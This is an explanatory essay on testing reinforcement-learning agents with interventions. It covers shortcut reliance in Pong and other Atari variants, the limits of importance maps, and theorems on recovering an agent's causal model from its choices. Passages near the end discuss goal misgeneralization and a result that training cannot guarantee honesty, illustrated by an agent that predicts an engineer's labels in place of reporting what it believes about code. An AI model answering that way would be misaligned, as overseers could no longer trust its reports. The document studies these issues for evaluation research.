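Delfosse and colleagues tested trained agents in two altered versions of Pong. In the first, the opponent is invisible but keeps playing. Deep networks trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, had an average score of 16.4 in the normal game but scored at the level of random play when the opponent was hidden.

In the second version, the opponent freezes after returning the ball and moves again only once the agent has hit the ball back. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) reports that PPO agents' average score fell from 16.0 in the normal game to −12.6 in this version. Agents trained on this version from the start scored 18.1, so it is no harder to learn. It may be easier to win, because the opponent has to start chasing each ball from wherever it froze.

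Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with six algorithms in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. DQN, MDQN, i-DQN and C51 estimate how much reward each action will bring, while PPO and IMPALA train an actor alongside a critic. The last column of the table shows how much of its lead over random play (which scores −20.6) each player lost or gained.

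| Player | Normal game | Opponent frozen | Change in lead over random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 | −89% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | −93% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | −70% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| PPO, object masks | 18 | 12 | −16% |
| PPO, binary masks | 19 | 12 | −18% |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 | +55% |

IMPALA was hardly affected. Its weaker initial play can't fully explain this, because C51 was even weaker and its performance collapsed. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's smoother policy updates or its way of collecting data may help, but they didn't test this.

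The two agents with masks received images showing only the game's objects, including the opponent's paddle, yet they depended on the paddle far less than ordinary PPO did. Some of the mask-based agents trained for 40 million frames instead of 200 million, but this probably doesn't explain the difference, because the PPO agents in the 2024 HackAtari paper trained for only 10 million frames and their performance still collapsed. A strong correlation therefore makes the shortcut available, but not every agent comes to depend on it.

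### What importance maps missed

An importance map, or saliency map, highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, make one by blurring a small patch of the image, running the network again and measuring how much the output changes:

S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

where π(I) is the list of scores the network gives to the possible actions for the original image, and π(I′) is the same list for the blurred one. Repeating this across the image gives a value of S for each patch.

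Delfosse and colleagues made importance maps for Pong agents, and the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. When the opponent was hidden, the agents couldn't return the ball. The maps had correctly shown that the opponent's paddle affected the network's output, but not what the network used it for. They looked normal because a good player would also watch the ball to return it and the opponent to aim past it.

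Greydanus and colleagues had reached a different interpretation of another Pong agent, which won over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent toward the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. But as the ball approached, the importance map showed little besides the agent's own paddle. They concluded that the agent had overfit to this opponent, learning a precise series of moves that worked because the game is deterministic.

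The agent may well have overfit to its opponent, but the map is weak evidence that it ignored the ball. The agent had a memory, and the blur changed only the latest frame, so an agent that remembered the ball's path from earlier frames could produce the same map. Changing the opponent's movements during play would have tested the overfitting explanation more directly.

Greydanus and colleagues tested their importance maps on a cue they had planted. They trained imitators on screens where a few pixels at the top showed the expert's most probable action, much as de Haan and colleagues had printed the previous action. For a control group, the pixels were random. The two groups looked alike in play, but the maps clearly distinguished them. When 31 students compared an agent from each group, the share who judged the control agent more robust rose from 35.5% to 58.1% after they saw the maps. Importance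 maps can therefore expose reliance on a cue that has no legitimate use, but a Pong agent does have a legitimate reason to track the opponent's paddle.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about agents, across 11 papers, that cited importance maps as evidence. Only 3 of these claims had any further experimental support.

Atrey and colleagues then tested a popular claim about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the bricks, and maps that light up around the tunnel seem to show that the agent is aiming at it. The researchers used an editable version of the game to move the tunnel by shifting or mirroring the bricks. The bright region on the map didn't move with the tunnel as the claim implied it would. The agent may have learned something about one part of the screen instead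 of about tunnels in general.

"Exploratory Not Explanatory" concludes that importance maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. Its Breakout experiment compared maps with other maps, so it doesn't show where the agent would have sent the ball after the tunnel moved. The Pong tests are more direct because they measure how well the agent plays.

### Deleting the opponent from the agent's input

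Delfosse and colleagues discovered the shortcut with agents they call SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents), which make decisions in steps that a person can inspect. First, a program lists the objects on the screen with their positions. Fixed formulas then calculate relations between the objects, such as vertical distance. A small network, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses actions from these numbers. After training, a standard algorithm converts the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that people can read.

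In the Pong example, the SCoBot's decision tree chose the agent's move from the vertical distance between the two paddles. This was direct evidence only about the SCoBot, but the test with the hidden opponent suggested that ordinary deep networks had a similar weakness.

The design also lets a person delete an object from the list. SCoBots trained without the opponent scored 17.5 in the normal game, compared with 17.2 for those that received everything. So an agent can win without knowing where the opponent is. According to Delfosse and colleagues, it can win by returning steep shots that the opponent has difficulty catching. The agents trained without the opponent also lacked some other inputs and actions, such as colors, so the two scores don't isolate the effect of removing the opponent.

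The edited SCoBots could also play when the opponent was hidden. They never receive the opponent's position, so hiding the opponent changes nothing for them. The repair was successful, but we learn little from it about why the original agents failed.

Another fix keeps the opponent in the input but adds a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball. Delfosse and colleagues observed that agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent. The extra reward also made early learning easier, since agents at that stage hit a winning shot about every 820 steps, compared with every 2,230 for a random player. But both fixes require someone who knows which object matters.

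### Why test agents on easier games?

HackAtari, the software used to freeze the opponent, changes Atari games by overwriting values in their memory while they run. Blüml and colleagues argue that researchers should use it mainly to make games easier. When an agent fails at a harder version, the added difficulty may be the reason, and people might fail too. If people play the new version at least as well as the original, difficulty is unlikely to explain the agent's failure.

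In Freeway, for example, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. When Blüml and colleagues stopped all the cars, people's average score rose from 17.7 to 35.8. PPO's score fell from 31 to about 8, and DQN's fell from 27 to 0.

They tested the six algorithms, along with several agents that receive objects instead of raw pixels, on 32 variations of 17 games. For 15 of the games, they also recruited people online. Each person practiced one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for 15 minutes, then played a variation for another 15. They give the number of participants as 134 in one place, but elsewhere they report that 160 people finished and that they analyzed data from 128 of them, excluding those who had stopped playing or had technical problems.

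People's scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly on Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and more clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where it rearranged the maze. IMPALA lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games, and the other algorithms generally lost more. Color changes had little effect on the agents that received objects. The SCoBots with decision trees lost less than 30% on 9 games, but changes to how a game worked still caused large drops for all the object-based agents.

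The comparison between people and agents is uneven. People always played the variation second, after more practice, and could keep learning while they played it, whereas the agents' training had ended. The sample instruction page for Freeway also told players that the cars would be stopped. Only eight or nine people played each game.

The human evidence is especially weak for Pong. The players were poor at the normal game, averaging −15.2, while the professional testers in earlier research averaged 14.6. Freezing the opponent raised the players' average by 3 points, well within the uncertainty of the two measurements. This counts as a 55% gain because they started so close to random play, whereas IMPALA's 3-point loss counts as only 10%. Agents that learned the frozen version scored 18.1, which is better evidence that it is no harder than ordinary Pong.

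Some of the other games fail this check. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to her joey while monkeys attack her. When Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and falling coconuts, PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0. But in the 2024 HackAtari paper, PPO agents trained on this safe version also scored 0. In the normal game, agents can earn points by punching monkeys, which the safe version doesn't have. The drop shows that the agents never learned to reach the joey, but it doesn't show that a misleading cue guided them.

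Color changes are ambiguous in another way. DQN's score in Breakout fell from 123 to 4 when the paddle and ball turned red, perhaps because the network no longer recognized them. If a score drops when a game gets easier, greater difficulty can't be the reason, but researchers still have to find out what is. Pong is a more convincing case of a shortcut because researchers had identified a specific cue and intervened on it.

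### Removing, freezing or misplacing the paddle

A skeptic could say that the Pong agents failed only because the frozen version was unlike their training data. During training, the ball and the opponent's paddle are almost always at nearly the same height, so the networks rarely received frames with the two far apart. A game can be easier for people and still be unfamiliar to a network. The success of agents that learned the frozen version doesn't answer this objection, because that version was familiar to them.

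Hiding the paddle is the most vulnerable to the objection that the agent is reacting to an unfamiliar picture, because the normal game always shows an opponent. It changes the pixels but not the state of the game, which Atrey and colleagues call a distortion. Hiding a cue is most informative when the agent plays as before, as when Shah and colleagues made the coins in CoinRun invisible. When the agent's play collapses, as in Pong, it may have depended on the hidden cue or may be reacting badly to an odd picture.

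Freezing the opponent's paddle is a better test because both paddles stay visible and the game itself draws them. It also lets a tester predict which balls the agent will miss. Suppose the opponent hits the ball at height 100 and freezes there, and the ball reaches the agent at height 160. An agent that puts 70% of the weight on the opponent's position and 30% on the ball's goes to 118 and misses. If the ball flies nearly flat and arrives at 104, the same agent goes to about 101 and hits it. An agent that is only confused by the unfamiliar sight of a frozen paddle should miss flat and slanted shots alike. The published scores don't separate the two kinds of shot, but returning flat shots could explain why most agents still did somewhat better than random play.

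The best way to isolate what an agent relies on is to move the opponent's paddle to a misleading height, chosen at random each time the ball approaches. Suppose the ball arrives at height 60 and the tester has put the opponent's paddle at 150. An agent that follows the ball goes to 60, one that follows the opponent goes to 150, and the 70:30 agent goes to 123. A confused agent should show no consistent pattern. After many trials, the tester could estimate how much weight the agent gives to each object, which is nearly impossible in the normal game because the two heights almost always agree. Lee's swaps of the drone's inputs worked similarly.

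The test would also need a control, like the blue lamp for the charging robot. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this kind of design in Breakout. The researchers recolored the bricks in one test and the score display and nearby wall in another, changing a similar number of pixels each time.

Neuwirth and Riley ran a test similar to the misleading-height test in Pong. They programmed a second opponent that tracked the ball only when it was coming toward the opponent's side, and moved up or down at random when the ball was heading for the agent. During the random movement, the opponent's paddle was still visible but carried no information about the ball. Agents trained against an opponent that always tracked the ball did no better against this one than random play would have. They did equally badly against people. The paper reports only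 these results and not where the agents moved their paddles, so the results don't fully rule out confusion.

IMPALA and the agents with masks played well against the frozen opponent, even though they too had rarely or never seen the opponent's paddle far from the ball. Unfamiliarity alone therefore doesn't ruin an agent's play. The best explanation for the other agents' collapse is that they relied on the opponent's paddle, although unfamiliarity may have made their losses worse.

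*JAXtari* (2026) rebuilds Atari-style games in editable code, so researchers can place a paddle where they want it without overwriting a running game's memory. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses HackAtari to test agents trained on 13 games, including Pong, and proposes describing objects by their relations to each other instead of their absolute positions. Relational descriptions wouldn't remove the Pong shortcut by themselves, because the SCoBot relied on a relation, the distance between the two paddles.

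### Does the agent want to match its opponent?

Delfosse and colleagues describe the Pong shortcut as goal misalignment and compare it to CoinRun. But the CoinRun agent kept its skills, while most Pong agents start losing when the shortcut fails. They may still be trying to return the ball and using the opponent's paddle to locate it, as the sailor uses his barometer to predict a storm. Or they may have no goal and have learned only to move up or down depending on what is on the screen.

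A tester could look for a goal of matching the opponent by watching what the agent does when the opponent's paddle moves up and down with no ball in play. An agent that uses the paddle only to locate the ball would have no reason to follow it, but an agent that has the goal of staying level with its opponent should follow it anyway. An agent that has only learned to respond to the paddle might follow it too, so the tester would also need to check whether the agent takes an unfamiliar route to get level, such as going around an obstacle.

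## What responses to interventions can reveal about an agent's causal model

The Pong tests changed one thing at a time and measured whether the agent still won. Such tests can show what an agent relies on, but not which causes it links to which effects. Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent copes well with a very wide range of interventions, a tester who knows what the agent is trying to achieve could use its choices to work out a causal model of everything that affects its success.

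### Local interventions and regret

In this setting, an agent makes one decision, and a number called the utility measures how well things turn out. The environment consists of variables, some of which the agent may observe before deciding.

A local intervention replaces a variable's value with some function of that value alone, written do(X = f(X)). Examples include setting X to 1, moving an object two squares to the right, and flipping a switch from its current position. The tester may also hide some of the agent's observations or mix two interventions by carrying out one with probability q and the other with probability 1 − q.

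Richens and Everitt leave out wider classes of intervention because knowing which of them are possible would require already knowing the causal graph, which is what they are trying to infer. For example, an intervention can't make Y depend on X if X already depends on Y, because the graph would then contain a loop.

The tester tells the agent which intervention is in force, and the agent responds with a policy. Its regret is

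δ = (expected utility of the best policy) − (expected utility of the agent's policy)

with both terms measured after the intervention.

### Betting on X

Suppose an agent bets on whether X is 0 or 1, without seeing it, and wins one point if it is right. The tester announces that a machine will set X to 1 with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. If the agent thinks that an undisturbed X is 1 with probability p, its probability for X = 1 is now q + (1 − q)p. It should start betting on 1 when this passes 0.5, so the value of q at which it switches gives

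p = (0.5 − q) / (1 − q).

If the agent switches at q = 0.375, then p = 0.125 / 0.625 = 0.2.

Now the tester also sets a second variable, Y, tells the agent, and looks for the switch again.

| What the tester does to Y | Agent switches at q = | Implied p |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone | 0.375 | 0.2 |
| Sets it to 1 | 1/6 | 0.4 |
| Sets it to 0 | 4/9 | 0.1 |

If an agent changes its probability for X when it learns that someone has set Y, it treats Y as a cause of X. If it thought Y was only a sign of X, as a barometer reading is a sign of a storm, seeing Y = 1 would still change that probability, but learning that someone had set Y to 1 would not.

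The bets also show how often the agent expects Y to be 1, although it never bets on Y. If X and Y have no common cause, the 0.2 in the first row must be an average of 0.4 and 0.1, weighted by P(Y = 1) and P(Y = 0), so P(Y = 1) is 1/3. Richens and Everitt point out that, surprisingly, a single decision can reveal relations between variables that the agent never observes.

The table also implies that if the tester sets Y by flipping a coin, p should be 0.25 and the agent should switch at q = 1/3. An agent that had only memorized the table's three switching points would have no reason to switch there.

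### The three theorems

Theorem 1 covers agents with zero regret. For almost all decision tasks that meet two assumptions, the agent's policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that directly or indirectly affects the utility. The recovered model is the true one because the agent is optimal in the real environment.

The first assumption is that the agent's decision doesn't affect any variable that affects the utility. The betting game satisfies it because a bet on X doesn't change X. The second is that no single policy is best for every distribution of the environment's variables. If a bet on 1 always won, the agent would bet on 1 under every intervention, and its bets would reveal nothing about its causal model.

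"Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases. For example, if X changed how widely Y varies but not Y's average, and expected utility depended only on that average, none of the agent's choices would reveal the arrow from X to Y. The list of variables must also include every common cause, though the agent needn't observe them all.

The proof repeats the betting trick, starting with the variables that directly affect the utility. To study one variable, the tester fixes all the others and finds the mixture at which the agent's decision changes, which gives one probability. The tester then changes one of the fixed variables and repeats the search to see whether it directly affects the variable being studied. Using the probabilities already found, the tester does the same for the causes of those variables, and continues until no variables are left.

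Theorem 2 allows for regret up to δ. When δ is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities are bounded by an amount proportional to δ, and weak arrows may go undetected. In the betting game, an agent with regret of up to 0.08 could switch anywhere between q = 0.325 and q = 0.425 when Y is left alone, so the tester could conclude only that the true p is between 0.13 and 0.26. With Y set to 1, the range for p would be 0.35 to 0.44. These ranges don't overlap, so the tester could still tell that Y affects X. But an agent with regret of up to 0.15 could switch at q = 0.285 in both cases, and the comparison would no longer show that Y affects X.

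Theorem 3 shows the converse, that someone with the true causal model can calculate the best policy after any known intervention, for any utility that depends on the modeled variables. If the model is slightly wrong, the resulting policy has small regret.

Richens and Everitt also tested their procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables and showed that it can recover the causal structure from an agent's policies alone.

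### Can an agent fail and still have a causal model?

The theorems don't show that a fragile agent lacks a causal model.

Suppose the betting agent knows that p is 0.2, but nobody tells it that the machine now sets X to 1 in 90% of rounds. It keeps betting on 0 and loses 92% of the time. A tester who looked only at its losses might wrongly conclude that it understood nothing about X.

Theorem 3 doesn't support this inference, because it shows only that a causal model is enough to work out a good policy when the shift is known. An agent might have the model and still plan badly. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *General agents contain world models* that their method of inferring a model from performance can underestimate what such an agent knows.

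Failure is informative under stricter conditions. If an agent knows about the intervention, has the intended goal and calculates correctly, high regret means that its causal model is wrong. Otherwise, the failure might have another cause. For example, a CoinRun agent can see that the coin has moved, but nothing in its input indicates that the reward comes from touching the coin rather than reaching the wall.

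An agent's success under a few interventions doesn't establish much about its causal model. An agent that always bets on 1 has zero regret in every test where q is at least 0.5, whatever it believes about X. Richens and Everitt expect agents robust to a smaller set of shifts to still have some causal knowledge, but their theorems don't establish how much.

### What the theorem takes for granted

Most trained agents have no input that identifies the current intervention. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* objects that the theorem in effect assumes that the agent can sense interventions from outside the world, while real agents have to detect changes through their ordinary senses. Richens and Everitt reply that adapting to a known shift is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so any knowledge the easier task requires is also required for the harder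 one. This is a good reply when agents adapt successfully, but the objection still matters when they fail, because an agent may have a good causal model and not realize what has changed.

An agent can sometimes work out the change itself. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner that keeps probabilities for the state of the world and for which shift has occurred. Suppose the betting agent sees the result of each round and starts with a 10% probability that the machine sets X to 1 in 90% of rounds, and a 90% probability that there is no machine. After seeing X = 1 once, it should still bet on 0, but after seeing it twice in a row, its probability for the machine is 70% and it should switch to 1. An agent that never observes whether it won couldn't correct itself this way.

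The theorem also requires the tester to know the agent's utility. In the betting game, the tester assumed that the agent values correct bets on 1 and 0 equally. Suppose instead that the agent values a correct bet on 1 twice as much as a correct bet on 0 whenever Y is 1, and thinks that p is 0.2 whatever happens to Y. When the tester sets Y to 1 and q to 1/6, the agent assigns probability 1/3 to X = 1. A bet on 1 is then worth 2 × 1/3 and a bet on 0 is worth 1 × 2/3, which are equal, so the agent switches bets at exactly this value of q.

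This agent can also match the other two rows of the table. Suppose a correct bet on 1 is worth 0.8 points to it when Y is 0, and it thinks that an undisturbed Y is 1 in one round out of six. When the tester sets Y to 0, it switches at q = 4/9. When the tester leaves Y alone, a correct bet on 1 is worth 1 point on average, so it switches at q = 0.375. Unlike the original agent, this one doesn't believe that Y affects X, but the value it places on a correct bet on 1 depends on Y. A tester who doesn't know what the agents value can't use the table to tell them apart.

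In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out that Richens and Everitt treat the utility as given, although an agent may have learned a different goal from the one in training. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both throughout training. The original CoinRun levels are ambiguous between reaching the coin and reaching the right end. Friedl and colleagues prove that if training in such an environment does not favor any of the equally capable agents over the others, it may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations.

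The assumption that decisions don't affect the environment excludes most robots and game agents. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their surroundings, including in tasks with a series of decisions.

Their short early version, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), shows what such a method may leave out. In its example, the agent's decision affects X, and X may affect Y. The numbers fit a utility that rewards the agent for matching Y. The tester sets X to 0 with probability q and otherwise sets Y to 1. The agent switches its decision from 1 to 0 at q = 5/7, which implies that Y is 0 with probability 0.7 when X is 0. When X is 1, that probability is 0.1, so X affects Y. But the algorithm doesn't recover how the decision affects X. With a game agent,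 the tester would learn what follows from being beside the wall but not what pressing "right" does.

The theorem is also hard to apply in practice, because it assumes that the tester can find out exactly what the agent would do under every mixture of interventions. The experiments on trained agents covered only a few. Levine lists as an open problem how many trials a tester would need if each trial gave only one action, drawn at random from the agent's policy.

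### Changing the goal instead of the world

Richens and colleagues study agents that receive a goal along with their observations. They ask what an agent's choices reveal when its goal changes, without any intervention on the environment.

Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one place and then another. The environment is fully observed, and its transition probabilities (the chance of each next state after each action) stay fixed. The tester offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and sees which one it pursues.

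Suppose pulling a lever sometimes opens a gate. The agent has 100 pulls and can aim to open the gate either at most k times or more than k times. Its first move shows which goal it has chosen. If it aims for more than k when k is below 70, and for at most k when k is 70 or higher, the lever evidently opens the gate about 70% of the time.

Let n be the greatest number of subgoals in a sequence that the agent can handle, and suppose it always succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in a recovered transition probability P is at most

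√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.11 when n = 51 and 0.03 when n = 501. By contrast, an agent that only has to reach the right state at the next step may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

An experiment in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions recovered accurate probabilities even though every agent failed completely at some goals. The average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

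Transition probabilities describe what an agent's actions lead to, but not how variables affect each other within a single step. Suppose pressing a button makes a lamp light and a bell ring together 70% of the time, and otherwise does nothing. An agent that knows this can pursue any goal involving the lamp and the bell without knowing whether the current passes through the lamp to the bell or through the bell to the lamp. But the transition probabilities don't determine whether the bell will still ring if someone unscrews the bulb.

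Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to adapt to changes in its environment than to pursue new goals in the same environment. A CoinRun agent could therefore learn to achieve every goal its training levels allowed without learning whether the coin or the wall brings reward.

### The agent's own model

The agent's choices in the betting game can be used to calculate its belief about p even if that belief is wrong. If an undisturbed X equals 1 in 60% of rounds, an agent that switches at q = 0.375 is losing points, but its choices still imply that it believes p is 0.2.

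Richens and colleagues make this precise by changing one assumption. They require the agent to choose nearly as well as possible according to its own model, rather than to succeed nearly as often as possible in the real environment. The same algorithm then recovers the agent's model to the same accuracy, even if that model is false.

The new assumption includes the claim that the agent has a model and mostly acts on it, so the recovered model can't be used as evidence for that claim. Richens and colleagues note that other methods for inferring beliefs from choices can assign a model and a utility even to a policy that acts entirely at random. A tester therefore needs to check whether the inferred model predicts choices that weren't used to infer it, such as the switch at q = 1/3 when a coin flip sets Y.

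Passing this check would not show what happens inside the agent. The *summary* post argues that "world model" is a misleading term for what the theorem recovers, because the term normally implies some part that the agent consults when it decides. The post compares the theorem with the classic result that a person whose bets obey certain rules acts as if maximizing a utility function. That result doesn't show that the person calculates utilities.

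Evidence about an agent's internal structure has to come from looking inside the agent. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 experiment by Li and colleagues on a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network had an internal representation of the board. When researchers edited this representation, the predicted moves changed to match the edited board, even for boards that couldn't have occurred in training. Editing the Sokoban agent's internal plans similarly changed its behavior.

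Richens and colleagues warn that this kind of argument can become circular. Assuming that an agent will respond consistently to interventions on its model is nearly the same as assuming that it has a causal model. The Othello and Sokoban researchers measured the response instead of assuming it, so their evidence is sound for the edits they tried.

An agent may not answer honestly when asked what it believes, though asking may seem easier than testing how it responds to interventions. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one that is most probable according to the agent's own model. They prove that if a training method relies on feedback about the agent's behavior and doesn't favor some capable agents over others, it can't guarantee honesty, even when all the feedback is correct.

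In one example, an agent learns to judge whether computer code is correct from labels provided by a human engineer. If the engineer labels all the training code correctly, the agent may learn either to report whether the code works or to predict what the engineer would say, since both policies get full marks. The two policies give different answers only on code with errors too subtle for the engineer to notice. This theorem means that training can't guarantee an honest policy, but a training method might still make one likely, for instance if the honest policy is easier to learn.

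Interventions can also show what an agent is able to do, as distinct from what it believes. In *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions*, Verma and Srivastava (2021) have a robot carry out sequences of instructions in a simulator and record which succeed. If a delivery robot has only handled blue crates, someone learning from its records might think that it can only deliver blue ones. Giving the robot a red crate would show whether this is true. This method produces a causal model of the robot's abilities, which would be the same whether or not the robot itself represented color as important.

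### Two models that fit the same record

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well an observer who has watched an agent in one environment can predict its choices in another. They assume that the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximize and has data on the results of every decision. They also assume that the agent is "grounded," meaning that its model correctly predicts what follows from each decision in the original environment. The sequence model in the prize-or-frog game would not be grounded, because it was wrong about the results of its own choices.

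In their main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure also affects recovery, and 40% of the patients in the original environment have good blood pressure. The system then has to treat patients who take a second drug that gives them all good blood pressure. The table shows the recovery rates predicted by two causal models, both of which fit all the original data.

| | Original patients | With the second drug, first model | With the second drug, second model |
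|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment 1 | 60% | 80% | 40% |

A system with the first model will choose treatment 1, and a system with the second will choose treatment 0. The models make different predictions for the 60% of patients whose blood pressure would have been poor without the drug. In the first model, none of them recover with treatment 0 and two-thirds recover with treatment 1. In the second, all of them recover with treatment 0 and none with treatment 1. The original data can't show which model is right, because none of these patients had good blood pressure in that data.

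Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a choice. Here the observer could rule out treatment 0 if

P(good blood pressure and recovery, with treatment 1) + P(good blood pressure and no recovery, with treatment 0) > 1.

In the original data these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2, so their sum is 0.6, far below 1. All the patients with good blood pressure recovered with treatment 1, and half of them recovered with treatment 0. At those rates, the sum would exceed 1 if more than two-thirds of the original patients had good blood pressure. The drug would then change too few patients to reverse the comparison.

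An observer can predict more if the agent is also grounded in other environments, such as one where experimenters have already changed some variables. If the agent knows only that something about blood pressure will change, but not what, the observer can't rule out any choice the agent might make, however much data there is.

Uncertainty about an agent's goal widens the range of choices it might make. With the correct goal, the agent could rate treatment 1 at most 0.4 below treatment 0, on a scale where guaranteed recovery counts as 1. If it instead pursues a proxy that is satisfied in at least 90% of the cases where patients recover, the limit that Bellot and colleagues derive rises to 0.64. If the proxy could be anything, the data would not limit how the agent rates the treatments.

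Some of a system's beliefs can't be inferred from its choices even when the environment stays the same. Suppose we want to know how many of the original patients the system thinks it harms by choosing treatment 1, meaning that they don't recover but would have with treatment 0. The 40% who would recover with treatment 0 and the 40% who would not recover with treatment 1 could be entirely different patients or the same ones. So the system might believe that it harms nobody or that it harms 40% of its patients, and it would make the same choices either way.

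These limits apply to an agent that maximizes a known utility and understands its training environment correctly. If an agent does neither, an observer can infer even less from its behavior in training about what it will do elsewhere.

### Moving the dock or rewiring it

In the game experiments, researchers mostly moved or hid objects. Another kind of intervention changes the consequences of an action. Richens and Everitt take from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) the idea that an agent would change its behavior if it knew its actions had different consequences.

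The charging-dock robot described earlier can be tested with two interventions. The first moves the dock, which changes where the robot has to go, but docking still charges the battery. The second rewires the dock so that it drains the battery, while everything in view stays where it was. A robot that follows the dock by sight will pass the first test even if it has no model of what docking does. The second test is harder to pass by following cues, because all the cues still point to the dock.

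The second test is informative only if the robot has a chance to learn about the change. If nobody tells it and its policy is fixed, it will drive to the dock at first, however well it understood the old wiring, so this behavior is not evidence about its causal model. A robot that monitors its battery might leave after a while, which would be better evidence.

If the engineers retrain the robot with the rewired dock, reinforcement learning will probably teach it to stay away. But this would also happen to a robot that had learned only responses to cues, since training would replace one response with another. The retraining therefore shows that the robot and its training procedure together adapt to consequences, but not that the robot's policy represented those consequences beforehand.

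The most informative version of the test is to tell the robot about the new wiring and let it act without further training, which is the case Richens and Everitt's theorem covers. A robot whose goal is to charge and that can use a causal model should avoid the dock on its first attempt. A robot whose goal is to be near the lamp above the dock might go there anyway, so the tester would still have to work out whether the robot's model or its goal explains what it did. The robot also needs to understand the message, and the policies in the driving and game experiments had no input for one.

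In CoinRun, moving the coin was an intervention of the first kind, while making the wall permeable changed the effect of moving right at one point in the level. The agent wasn't warned and couldn't retrain, so the fact that it continued through the wall doesn't show whether it would have stopped if it had been told about the change.

### Why intention depends on the agent's model

*The Reasons that Agents Act* tests whether an outcome was one of an agent's reasons for acting by asking whether the agent would act differently if that outcome were guaranteed. The answer depends on whose causal model we use to predict what the agent would do.

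Suppose a garden robot waters a plant. The plant's survival is worth 10 points to the robot, and watering subtracts 1 point. The robot believes that the plant will survive with probability 0.9 if it waters and 0.2 if it doesn't, so it expects 10 × 0.9 − 1 = 8 points from watering and 10 × 0.2 = 2 points from not watering.

If the plant's survival were guaranteed, the robot would get 9 points for watering and 10 for doing nothing, so it would stop watering. By this test, the robot's reason for watering was the plant's survival.

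In fact, a hidden sprinkler already waters the plant, which survives with probability 0.9 whatever the robot does. If we run the same test with the true model, watering earns 8 points on average and doing nothing earns 9. Guaranteeing survival raises these to 9 and 10. Doing nothing is better with or without the guarantee, so survival doesn't count as a reason under this test. Yet the robot was trying to keep the plant alive, and only its belief about watering was wrong.

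The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose there is no sprinkler and the plant depends on the robot, but the robot believes that watering has no effect on the plant. It still values the plant, but it waters to empty its heavy tank, which is worth 3 points to it. Under the true model, with the plant's chance of survival at 0.9 if watered and 0.2 if not, as before, watering brings 9 + 3 − 1 = 11 points and doing nothing brings 2. If emptying the tank became worthless, watering would still be better under the true model, at 8 points against 2, so the plant's survival would therefore seem reason enough to water. But the robot would stop watering, because under its own model watering would now lose 1 point and achieve nothing.

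A tester who wants to run the original test on a real robot must therefore make sure the robot believes that the plant's survival is guaranteed. If the tester installed a second sprinkler without telling the robot, the plant would be guaranteed to survive, but the robot would keep watering it.
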